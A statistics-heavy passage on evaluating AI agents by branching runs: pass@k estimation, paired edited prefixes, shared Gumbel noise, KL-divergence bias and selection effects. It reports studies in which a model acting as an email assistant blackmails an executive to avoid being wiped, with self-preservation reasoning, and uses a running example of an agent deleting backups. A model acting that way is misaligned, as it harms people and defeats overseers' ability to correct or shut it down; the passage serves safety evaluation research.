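Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) methods deliberately make copies. An SMC sampler builds many partial texts, called particles, in parallel and gives each a weight. When the weights become too unequal, it resamples by drawing a new set of particles with replacement, in proportion to weight, and resetting all the weights to the same value. Heavy particles then appear several times and light ones disappear. Kish's formula applied to the new weights would give the full number of particles, so the evaluator has to merge the copies before applying it. Even then the result may be too high,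 because different particles can share a prefix.

The alternative is to choose distinct particles and correct their weights. If particle i is kept, the Horvitz-Thompson correction divides its weight wᵢ by πᵢ, the probability of keeping it. The particle contributes wᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is still wᵢ.

If four particles have weights 5, 1, 1 and 1 and only two can be kept, the heavy one always survives and keeps its weight of 5. One of the other three also survives, each with probability 1/3, and its weight becomes 3, so the total weight stays at 8. If the sampler instead drew two particles with replacement, in proportion to weight, it would pick the heavy one twice with probability (5/8)², or 0.39, and lose the other three.

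Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, compared the two approaches by estimating the probability that a model's output begins with a given passage after a program has converted it into other units, such as from bytes to words. Many outputs convert to the same passage, sometimes too many to sum their probabilities exactly. The table shows how much the logarithm of the estimate varied over eight seeds for the better of their two SMC methods and for sampling without replacement.

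| Task | SMC with replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten encyclopedia paragraphs, simple byte model | 7.86 | 0.170 |
| One paragraph, GPT-2 | 3.23 | 0.395 |
| DNA to amino acids | 0.107 | 0.062 |

The figures are standard deviations in nats, the units of natural logarithms. At 7.86 nats, an estimated probability is typically off by a factor of about 2,600, while at 0.170 nats the factor is 1.19.

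Not all of this gain comes from avoiding duplicates, because the methods also extend texts differently. The SMC method adds one randomly chosen symbol to each particle, while the other method tries every symbol that could still lead to the passage and then chooses which texts to keep. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues attribute the improvement to both changes together. One could separate their effects by trying every symbol and then resampling with replacement. Adding one symbol to each particle and then sampling without replacement would not help, because there would be only as many candidates as places and the method would keep them all.

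Their tests of how often to resample hint at the role of duplicates. Resampling adds noise, but the SMC method doesn't work without it. On the first task, more frequent resampling raised the method's standard deviation from 5.1 to 9.8 nats. But without any resampling, every seed failed on at least one paragraph. Even at its best setting, the method was 30 times as variable as sampling without replacement.

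An agent's next step is a whole message, so an evaluator cannot list every possible one as this method requires. She can still avoid duplicates when choosing from saved prefixes by drawing without replacement. If she has 50 prefixes and can continue only 20, drawing with replacement would give her about 16.6 different prefixes on average. Some methods for rare events deliberately copy prefixes and divide the original's weight among the copies.

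### Estimating pass@k from a pool of runs

Subsets of one pool of runs can overlap even if the pool contains no copies. This matters for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

When "success" means a harmful act, pass@k is the chance of at least one such act in k runs. With p = 0.2 and k = 5, that chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.672.

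The obvious estimate replaces p with the observed share of successes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this plug-in estimate is too low on average, and introduces an unbiased one. Suppose that c of n runs succeeded. Any k different runs from the pool are a fair sample of k independent runs, so the share of such subsets that contain a success is an unbiased estimate. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k runs and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways to choose only failures, which gives

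$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Ten runs with 2 successes have 252 subsets of size k = 5, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 0.778, compared with 0.672 for the plug-in estimate.

The plug-in is equivalent to drawing five runs with replacement. Some draws include the same run more than once, so they have fewer than five distinct chances of success. If p is 0.2, the plug-in happens to give the right answer in this example, but other pools of ten runs would contain more or fewer successes. Averaged over all possible pools, the plug-in gives 0.594, while the unbiased estimator gives exactly the correct value, 0.672.

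Duplicate records in the pool reintroduce the bias. If a cache had turned five runs into ten records, two of each, the unbiased formula would average only 0.576. The formula also requires each run to start from scratch. In the disk-space example, five continuations of one randomly chosen prefix include at least one deletion 55% of the time, compared with 67% for five fresh runs, because when a prefix is unlikely to lead to a deletion, all five continuations often lack one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises another misuse, treating the test cases for one program as separate attempts.

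*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate of pass@k requires a pool of at least k runs. This is because the expected value of any estimate from n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas pass@k is a polynomial of degree k.

Even a sound pass@k estimate may not describe an agent's reliability. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that on a test that never changes, pass@k equals the success rate of an agent that searches k attempts for a successful run and then replays it blindly. It also notes that each run changes the application's state, so a user may not be able to try again from the same starting point.

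### Many numbers from one pool

The 252 five-run subsets of the ten runs overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than 252 independent groups of five. If p = 0.2, the result from one group of five, which is 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.469. The average over 252 independent groups would have a standard deviation of 0.030. The average over the overlapping subsets has a standard deviation of 0.289, so they provide about as much evidence as 2.6 independent groups. That is still more precise than splitting the ten runs into two separate groups, which gives a standard deviation of 0.332.

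*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends a pool of at least 2k to 4k runs per problem. The example meets the lower limit, yet its standard error is 0.29. The advice makes more sense for an average over many problems, where errors from different problems partly cancel. The evaluator can compute the error bar for such an average by treating each problem as a cluster.

Evaluators often calculate several values from the same runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes using one set of 200 samples to estimate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. Each estimate is unbiased, but all three depend on the number of correct samples, c, so a set with unusually many correct samples raises them together. With ten runs and a success probability of p = 0.2, the estimates of pass@1 and pass@5 have a correlation of 0.90. A smooth curve of pass@k against k therefore doesn't show that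 the estimates are precise.

The correlation also affects averages over k. The mean of these two estimates has a standard error of 0.20, but treating them as independent would give 0.16. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to the counts and averages pass@k over a range of k, so it includes the covariance between the values.

Bootstrapping the pool cannot supply the missing evidence, because even 10,000 redraws of an evaluator's ten runs contain only outcomes she has already seen. The redrawn pools also contain duplicates, so if she applies the unbiased formula to each one, the results average 0.672 (the plug-in value) rather than the 0.778 she got from the original pool. An interval taken directly from the redraws therefore tends to be too low.

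When all ten runs in the pool fail, the bootstrap interval has zero width, as does the interval from the usual standard error formula. But a one-sided 95% confidence bound allows a per-run success rate p of up to 0.26, since only higher values would produce ten failures less than 5% of the time. At p = 0.26, pass@5 is 0.78.

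## Comparing continuations from edited and unedited prefixes

To find out what makes an agent misbehave, an evaluator can take a prefix, change one sentence, fact or tool output in it, generate continuations from both versions and compare how often the agent misbehaves in each. In the disk-space example, she might edit the tool output that lists the backups so that it marks them as the only copies.

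If a researcher changes a tool output from step 5 of a transcript but keeps the agent's messages from steps 6 to 10, those messages still reflect the old output. The comparison then leaves out any effect the edit would have had by changing those messages. To measure the whole effect, the researcher has to cut the transcript directly after the edit and let the agent write steps 6 to 10 again.

Macar and colleagues used the first kind of comparison to study how a hint affects a model. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence, the first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations each time. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was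 usually gradual, so the hint seems to have biased many small steps.

### Why shared prefixes help

Suppose the edited tool output is the last thing the agent reads before the branch point at step 10, and the edit halves every prefix value. The deletion rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The evaluator has 20 prefixes and generates 10 continuations from each version of each one. If V is the value of a prefix and V′ its value after the edit, the estimated difference has variance

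$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(V') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,V')}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_w'^2}{nm}$$

where σ_w² and σ_w′² are the within-prefix variances before and after the edit. Here Var(V) = 0.03, Var(V′) = 0.0075, Cov(V, V′) = 0.015, σ_w² = 0.13 and σ_w′² = 0.0825. The variance is 0.0075/20 + 0.2125/200 = 0.00144, and the standard error is 0.038.

With 20 separate prefixes for each version, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be 0.054. The true difference of 0.1 would be less than two standard errors from zero. To match the precision of the shared design, she would need about 41 prefixes per version. If each prefix takes 9 units and each continuation takes 1, as before, the total would be 1,558 units instead of 580.

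To compute the error bar from data, she subtracts one count from the other for each prefix and treats the 20 differences as 20 independent observations. Suppose the differences in deletions out of ten, unedited minus edited, are:

| Difference | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prefixes | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.69, so the estimated difference in rates is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.169/√20, or 0.038. With the t multiplier for 20 prefixes, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18.

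Sharing prefixes doesn't always make the estimate more precise. If the edit brought every prefix to the same value, such as 0.1, the covariance would be zero and separate prefixes would be just as precise. If it lowered high values and raised low ones enough to reverse their order, the covariance would be negative and sharing would make the estimate less precise. In both cases, the evaluator would still need only one set of prefixes.

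Comparisons also justify more continuations per prefix than a single rate does, provided the edit has a similar effect everywhere. The best number for each version is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_w'^2}{\mathrm{Var}(V-V')} \times \frac{c_h}{2c_c}}$$

which is about 11 here, compared with 6 for estimating the deletion rate alone.

### Shared random numbers

The shared design still has sampling noise from the continuations. Using the same random draws for both versions, a technique known as common random numbers, can remove some of it. This is easiest to do for randomness in the environment. For example, if tools fail at random, the evaluator can make the same calls fail in both versions.

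The Gumbel-max trick lets the same random numbers be used to sample continuations from both the edited and unedited prefixes. For each possible next token, it draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for producing altered versions of student writing, records these numbers, changes the prompt and reuses them. If the text already exists and nobody recorded the numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer a set that would have produced it.

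The trick has a property called counterfactual stability, which *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses to keep an altered text close to the original. Suppose token A has probability 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the noise selects A. If an edit raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, the same noise must select A again.

In the best case, a single choice between two tokens decides whether the agent deletes the backups. With shared noise, any agent that deletes them after the edit would then also have deleted them without it. The table gives the standard errors for this case and for one where sharing noise removes only a tenth as much variance.

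| Prefixes | Random draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 0.054 |
| Shared | Separate | 0.038 |
| Shared | Shared, a tenth of the ideal gain | 0.037 |
| Shared | Shared, ideal case | 0.028 |

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much shared noise helps when comparing models instead of prefixes. For two small Llama models answering the same multiple-choice computer science questions, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same error by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models but was essentially zero for very different ones.

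Their general formula attributes all of the covariance between the two models' scores to shared noise. This is correct for one fixed question. Across many questions, some of the covariance arises because the same questions are hard for both models, and an evaluator gets the benefit of that part just by giving both models the same questions. They measured the covariance in their experiment separately for each question, so this does not affect the savings.

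For agents, the gain from sharing noise probably fades quickly. Once the two texts differ by one token, the same noise acts on different probabilities, and in a long run the texts have thousands of tokens left in which to diverge. The method also requires control over the sampler, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a fixed seed may not provide it on a hosted model. Each pair of continuations still needs its own fresh noise.

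Shared noise leaves the two rates unchanged but changes how often the paired outcomes differ. Suppose the edit lowers V from 0.5 to 0.25 for a given prefix. With separate draws, 37.5% of pairs have a deletion only in the unedited version and 12.5% only in the edited one. With ideal shared draws, the figures are 25% and 0%. The difference is 0.25 in both cases, so she should report that rather than the share of pairs in which the edit "prevented" a deletion. Rankings based on paired wins can also change depending on whether the draws are shared. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers, a Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself under separate draws but ranked first alone under shared draws.

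### Replacing one sentence at a time

Researchers have used this kind of comparison to find which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They first applied it to maths problems, looking for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large effect on the reasoning that follows. For each sentence in a finished solution, they cut the solution off just before that sentence and had the model continue to an answer 100 times, each time writing a new sentence in its place. They compared these answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence.

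When a sentence is removed, the model often writes much the same sentence again, which would hide the effect of removing it. The researchers therefore used a second model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used these to calculate how similar the new sentence was to the old one. They kept a continuation only if the similarity was below 0.8, the median for all the replacements in their data.

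In 20 solutions, ten correct and ten incorrect, sentences containing plans or doubts had larger effects than those containing calculations or recalled facts. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, but the model was on course to answer 20, and its chance of answering correctly declined from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. The chance rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, which began converting the number to decimal. Interrupting the model to get an immediate answer did not reveal this turning point.

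Each batch of continuations is used in two comparisons. For example, the batch that starts after sentence 12 keeps sentence 12 but replaces sentence 13. If that batch has too many correct answers by chance, sentence 12 will seem to help and sentence 13 will seem to hurt. When no sentence has any effect and the researcher uses every continuation, neighbouring estimates have a correlation of −0.5. A peak immediately followed by a dip may therefore come from a single unusual batch.

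Macar and colleagues applied the method to a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

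Removing a sentence once may have little effect if the model soon repeats the idea. They therefore defined resilience as the number of times they had to intervene before the idea stopped reappearing. Their algorithm generates a continuation and finds the new sentence closest to the removed one. If the match is close enough, the algorithm cuts the text there, generates again from that point and adds one to the count. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that survival is the model's main goal, disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category.

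A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, compares outcomes when the sentence is present with outcomes when its idea is absent from all the later reasoning. By this measure, self-preservation statements had almost no effect on blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

### Few prefixes with many continuations, or the reverse

The blackmail study examined a few pieces of reasoning intensively. For a study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues instead generated many pieces of reasoning and only one continuation from each sentence. A model decided whether to interview job candidates, using eight résumés with four different names each, and they generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each combination of résumé and name.

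A single continuation gives almost no information about the effect of a particular sentence, so the researchers sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups with similar meanings and averaged the change in the interview rate over each group. Across the four names, there are 2,000 pieces of reasoning per résumé. With one continuation from each piece at a given sentence position, the total is the same as for 20 pieces with 100 continuations each.

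The two designs suit different questions. Suppose the true effect of a type of sentence has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pieces of reasoning, and the difference between one continuation with the sentence and one without it has a sampling variance of 0.4.

| Pieces of reasoning | Continuations per sentence | Standard error for one sentence | Standard error for the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
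| 20 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.014 |

The first design can identify an important sentence in a particular transcript if its effect is large. The second gives a better estimate of the average effect of such sentences, but requires a hundred times as many original runs.

In the hiring study, noting that the decision was only whether to interview the candidate raised the interview rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. But many of the listed effects are under 2 points. If a group's sentences occurred once in each of 2,000 pieces of reasoning, the standard error could be as high as 1.6 points. Selecting the largest effects also exaggerates them.

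The comparison also distinguishes sentences that cause a decision from those that only indicate it. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had very little effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

### Edits the model would not have written

An inserted sentence can change behaviour through its meaning or because it doesn't fit the text around it. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the blackmail reasoning. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the insertion point and chose those with the intended meaning.

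The off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model continued its previous line of thought after 11% of the on-policy insertions, compared with 25% to 28% of the off-policy ones.

An evaluator who used only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference to the model. Handwritten and on-policy sentences also differ in content. One handwritten example was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while an on-policy example dismissed the model's latest idea as speculative. The on-policy sentence is more specific, and would probably have more effect even if both fitted equally well. Macar and colleagues also used the model's token probabilities to help choose inserted sentences, but these still had less effect than the on-policy ones, so unlikely wording can't be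 the whole explanation for the weaker effect of handwritten sentences.

The result may not hold for other kinds of task. In maths problems, the model ignored 32% of on-policy insertions but only 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

If an evaluator has to use an off-policy edit, she can add a control edit that is equally artificial but leaves the meaning unchanged, such as a handwritten paraphrase. She can use the same prefixes for the unedited, paraphrased and edited versions. Suppose the deletion rate is 0.20 without edits, 0.15 after the paraphrase and 0.10 after the real edit. She can then attribute only half of the drop to the change in meaning.

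### Selection by the similarity filter

Filtering on the replacement sentence changes what the comparison measures, because the remaining continuations show what happens when the model itself writes something different, with each alternative weighted by how often the model generates it. In the disk-space example, the most common alternative to calling the backups redundant might be a reminder to keep them. Part of the measured effect would then come from adding the reminder rather than from removing the remark.

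When the threshold is a median taken over the whole dataset, one sentence may keep nearly all its replacements and another only a few. Estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain, according to the maths study. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning, tried 18 combinations of sampling settings and found that more random settings generally made the next sentences less alike. A threshold chosen under one setting may therefore pass a very different share of replacements under another.

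Filtering on the later text can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose that after the branch point the agent reads a disk-usage report in 40% of continuations. Reading it makes the agent more likely to call the backups redundant and more likely to delete them, but calling them redundant has no effect on whether the agent deletes them.

| | Share of continuations | Makes the remark | Deletes the backups |
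|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | 0.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Doesn't read it | 0.6 | 25% | 10% |

The overall deletion rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If the evaluator keeps only continuations without the remark, she keeps 55% of them, and in most of those the agent never read the report. Their deletion rate is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1)/0.55, or about 0.19. Avoiding the remark would then appear to prevent about a third of the deletions.

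Replacing the remark each time it appears, while keeping everything before it, would avoid this bias. The resilience algorithm works roughly this way, so the bias in counterfactual++ importance should be smaller than in the example. But the algorithm cuts at the closest match, which may not be the first. If an earlier match stays in the text, the continuation fails the filter, as do continuations in which the idea keeps returning.

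This matters most for the finding about plans. A model that blackmails someone has usually written a plan to do so. Requiring that no such plan appear anywhere in the reasoning therefore excludes most cases of blackmail, so the filter itself may account for some of the measured importance of planning sentences.

### The upward bias of estimated KL divergence

With six possible outcomes there is no single difference in rates to report. Macar and colleagues instead use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

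$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

P_k is the probability of outcome k when the sentence is replaced, and Q_k is its probability when the sentence stays. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Observed shares almost always differ a little by chance, so an estimate that substitutes them directly for P_k and Q_k is too high on average.

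For small differences, the divergence is approximately half the sum of (P_k − Q_k)²/Q_k. If the edit has no effect and each version has n continuations, the squared difference between the observed shares averages 2Q_k(1 − Q_k)/n. The expected estimate is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-Q_k}{n} = \frac{K-1}{n}$$

With two outcomes and 100 continuations per version, this floor is 0.01. For rates near one half, a real difference of 7 percentage points would produce the same value. If the versions have n₁ and n₂ continuations, the floor is (K − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2, so it rises when a filter removes some of them:

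| Outcomes | 100 and 100 | 50 and 100 | 10 and 100 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.0025 |

The formula is only a rough guide when some outcomes are rare. If nearly every continuation ends the same way, the floor is lower.

Macar and colleagues report a counterfactual++ importance of about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation statements. This is well below the floor for 100 continuations per version, whether they counted two outcomes or six. Near-certain outcomes could explain the low values, as could pooling the counts from all 20 pieces of reasoning before calculating the divergence. Pooling would give about 2,000 continuations per version if all passed the filter. With six outcomes, the floor would then be 0.0025, and the reported values would be about what one would expect from no effect.

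Smoothing is another possibility. Without smoothing or a similar adjustment, the estimate is infinite if an outcome occurs after the replacement but never with the original sentence. A common method adds one to every count, which makes the distributions more alike. With ten continuations per version, two possible outcomes, and observed shares of 0.5 and 0.9 for one of them, this lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.29.

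The paper's main text and appendices don't specify the smoothing, the pooling or the number of continuations that passed the filter, so readers can't compare the reported values with a definite floor. The upward bias alone would strengthen the conclusion that these statements matter little, since the true values would be even smaller. But smoothing can hide real effects, and pooling can cancel out opposite effects. A separate test supports the conclusion better. Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation statements into the reasoning, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. That test compares rates directly, so it doesn't have the KL bias.

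Before they required that the idea not reappear, they found that all categories of sentence had fairly similar importance, which they attribute to models repeating ideas after an edit. The floor may also help explain this result, since the categories would look similar if noise made up most of each estimate.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing one outcome, such as blackmail or no blackmail, and reporting the signed difference in rates. If the outcome occurs in 62 of 100 continuations from one prefix and 55 of 100 from the other, the difference is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no effect. The estimated divergence is 0.010, the same as the floor, but a reader who saw only that number could not tell that it was at the floor. Researchers should always report the number of outcomes with a KL estimate, since they count outcomes differently. For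 example, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, a post about an independent attempt to apply the maths method, calculates the divergence between accuracies, which have only two outcomes.

If she needs all six categories, she can estimate the floor by shuffling. She mixes the continuations from both versions of a prefix, divides them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the divergence with the same smoothing. The average over many shuffles is the floor, which she can subtract from the original estimate.

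### Matched runs without a shared seed

Akewar and Ranjan measured the recovery time that a checkpoint saves by running matched comparisons with a coding agent whose random seed they could not control. In one branch they saved the agent's state at a chosen step, and in the other they did not. Both branches then crashed at the same later step and recovered from the latest saved state, or from the beginning if there was none.

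The researchers chose two steps in each of 12 tasks, which made 24 comparisons, and ran each comparison twice. They randomised which branch ran first so that changes in server speed would not consistently favour one branch. In five comparisons, the checkpoint saved time in one pair of runs and lost time in the other. Their preset rules required one more pair for each of these, which brought the total to 53 pairs. They discarded none of the pairs.

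Discarding cases where the two measurements had opposite signs would have exaggerated the savings. Suppose a checkpoint really saves 15 seconds and the measured saving has a standard deviation of 15 seconds. Two measurements then have opposite signs about 27% of the time. If the researchers dropped those cases, the average saving in the rest would be 18.4 seconds. Taking a third measurement in those cases and averaging all three lowers the overall average to 15.8 seconds. This is still slightly too high because the third measurement is added only when the first two disagree, and those two average less than usual. Taking three measurements every time would remove the bias.

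For the ten tasks that the agent solved, checkpoints saved 49.4 seconds on average (95% interval 34.1 to 65.5). This average combines the first checkpoint in a task, which saved 100.0 seconds (72.4 to 131.1), with a second one a step later, which saved −1.1 seconds (−9.5 to 8.4) and so may have saved nothing. The intervals come from a bootstrap over whole tasks.

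## Choosing branch points after seeing the results

An evaluator with a stock of finished runs could branch at thousands of places, so she usually uses earlier results to choose among them. She may branch only from runs that misbehaved, report only the branch point with the largest effect, or add continuations where the first few look interesting. These are sensible ways to search, but the results she used were partly due to chance, and the usual estimates include that chance variation as if it were evidence.

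### Three kinds of selection

Branching only from runs that misbehaved overstates the average prefix value. In the disk-space example, the average at step 10 comes out as 0.35 instead of 0.20. More continuations would not reduce this bias.

Picking the largest effect creates a bias even when every single estimate is fair. Suppose a run has 12 branch points, V is 0.4 at all of them, and the evaluator generates 8 continuations from each. Each share has a standard error of √(0.24/8), or 0.173, and the difference between two neighbours has one of 0.245. There are 11 such differences, and the largest of 11 independent normal draws lies on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The largest apparent drop therefore averages

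$$1.59 \times 0.245 \approx 0.39$$

Typically, the success count would fall from five in eight to two in eight at some step where nothing happened. The calculation ignores the negative correlation between neighbouring drops, and including it would raise the figure slightly.

Adding continuations selectively causes two errors in opposite directions. Suppose V is 0.2 at many prefixes, and the evaluator generates 8 continuations from each. At about 20% of the prefixes, at least three continuations show the behaviour. She adds 24 more at each of those prefixes and pools all 32.

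| Estimate | Average |
|---|---|
| First 8 continuations, all prefixes | 0.20 |
| First 8, prefixes with a follow-up | 0.42 |
| All 32, prefixes with a follow-up | 0.25 |
| The 24 new ones, prefixes with a follow-up | 0.20 |
| Final pooled estimates, all prefixes | 0.17 |

The prefixes with a follow-up look too dangerous because their first batch, which was high partly by chance, still makes up a quarter of their data. The average over all prefixes is too low because the follow-ups correct the high estimates, while the low ones get no follow-up.

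### Measuring where coding runs fail

All three kinds of selection occur in the October 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who also checked some of their effects. They asked whether a language model that reads a failed transcript can identify the step where the agent lost the task. They measured V along 47 failed runs, using 15,576 continuations, and compared the drops in V with the steps that four models had marked as the first mistake.

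They took failed runs only from tasks with two to six successes in eight runs. If the agent never solves a task, it has no chance of success to lose, and if it nearly always does, a failed run is a rare accident. But eight runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. On one Django task, the agent succeeded in two of the original eight runs and in none of 24 later ones, so its true success rate was probably close to zero.

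To rebuild a run, they executed its recorded commands in a fresh container, masked harmless differences such as timestamps, and compared every output with the record. They dropped a run at the first mismatch and replaced it with one of similar length and ending. Of 94 runs, 70 replayed completely, and most mismatches came from commands that print random values.

The retest at 30 branch points is weaker evidence than its median difference of 0.00 suggests, because half of those points had no successes in either round. At the other 15, the median difference was 0.125, about what chance produces with eight continuations.

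The sampling schedule had five stages:

| Stage | Continuations per point | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 | Every 5 steps up to step 50, then every 10, and just before the end |
| Narrowing | 8 | Midpoints of up to three intervals with a drop of at least 0.25 |
| Confirmation | 32 | Both ends of the largest drop |
| Point of no return | 24 | From the first screening point without a success |
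| Checking the labels | 16 | Just before and after each step that a model had marked |

Screening alone is weak evidence of a real drop, because in the example with a constant V of 0.4, at least one estimated drop of 0.25 or more would appear well over 90% of the time. Confirmation helps, but its 32 continuations include the first eight, so a chance drop of 0.39 would shrink to about 0.10 on average instead of zero.

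Random ups and downs also exaggerate the total loss if one adds up all the apparent drops. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the curve that comes closest to the estimates without ever rising. If three points with equal numbers of continuations have shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50, the fit replaces the last two with their average, 0.375, and the drop shrinks from 0.25 to 0.125.

Such a fit hides real recoveries. The study identified two by finding neighbouring points whose confidence intervals did not overlap, though chance might produce a few such cases among more than a thousand pairs. Recoveries can be more common in other settings. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had robots perform a scripted recovery movement before continuing, the chance of success rose and fell significantly over time in 8 of 20 runs.

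In 17 of the 47 coding runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the fitted loss. In the other 30, the agent's chance of success fell more gradually. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The step where this drop occurred was usually a harmless action such as reading a file, after which the agent pursued a wrong explanation of the bug.

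Only 7 of the models' 162 labels fell within the interval containing the largest drop. A better test is to measure V on both sides of a marked step, because the models chose these steps without seeing the curves. Of 95 such steps, 64 showed no drop and only four showed a drop of 0.2 or more, so the labels rarely mark large losses. They may still mark small ones, because with 16 continuations on each side the test could easily miss a true drop of 0.1.

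### A located step and a certified bound

To test how reliably the schedule finds the largest drop, Shen and colleagues treated each fitted curve as the truth, simulated new outcomes from it 20 times, and ran the schedule again without the label checks. It found the exact step in 28% of the simulations and came within three steps in 47%. It found the exact step more often on curves with one dominant drop (39%) than on gradual ones (22%). On artificial curves with a single drop of at least 0.4, it came within one step 94% of the time, so its lower accuracy on the real runs mostly reflects small drops of similar size.

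The point of no return is more stable. It is the earliest tested step from which the upper 95% confidence limit on V stays below 0.15. The limit is 0.10 with no successes in 24 continuations and 0.19 with one, so a step with even one success does not qualify. All 47 runs had a step that qualified.

The largest drop is the maximum of many noisy differences, so one or two changed outcomes can move it to a distant step. The bound, by contrast, is only a claim that V is low, which is true whether V is 0.02 or 0.08. If a lucky success delays certification by ten steps, the claim about the later step is still correct.

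But this search also involves selection, because it tests several points and keeps the earliest that passes. If V is exactly 0.15 at a point, that point passes with probability 0.85²⁴, or about 2%. With five such points, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%.

The shrinking step budget affects both results, since V can fall just because fewer steps remain. Overall, 31% of continuations used up their remaining steps. The share was 62% for continuations of runs that had originally reached the step limit and 6% for continuations of other runs.

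A second screening of ten runs allowed a full 100 steps from every branch point. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and moved later in the other four, twice to the end of the run. For a smaller model that often ran out of steps, it moved later in all ten runs. Deciding whether to restart an agent requires the value with the remaining step budget, but anyone using the drop to find the agent's mistake should check that it persists with a full budget.

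### What the restarts show about selection

The restart experiment contains a clear example of selection. The agent succeeded in 0.39 of new runs, against a predicted 0.45. Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the first step where the predicted success rate of a new run exceeded the estimated V by at least 0.10. In 13 of the 30 runs, this was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same, so restarting cannot improve the success rate.

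| Restart point | Runs | Predicted success after restart | Estimated success if continued | Observed success after restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Later | 17 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

For the first group, the whole predicted gain of 0.18 came from choosing cases where the original eight runs had been lucky or the continuations unlucky. The second group shows a real benefit, since the new runs were not used to choose the restart points. The gain of 0.24 is probably still somewhat too large, because a point was more likely to qualify if its estimated V was too low by chance.

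### Corrections for the choice

The simplest correction is to choose the branch points with one set of continuations and estimate the drop with another. After finding the largest drop among the 12 branch points, the evaluator generates new continuations at its two ends and uses only those in the estimate. If V is constant, the new difference averages zero.

To test all 11 drops on the same data, she needs a stricter threshold, because 11 independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 43% of the time. The Bonferroni correction sets that threshold by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The table compares the options when V is near 0.4, using one-sided tests and the normal approximation.

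| Design | Continuations | Chance of any false alarm | Smallest significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per point, no correction | 96 | 43% | 0.40 |
| 8 per point, Bonferroni | 96 | 5% | 0.64 |
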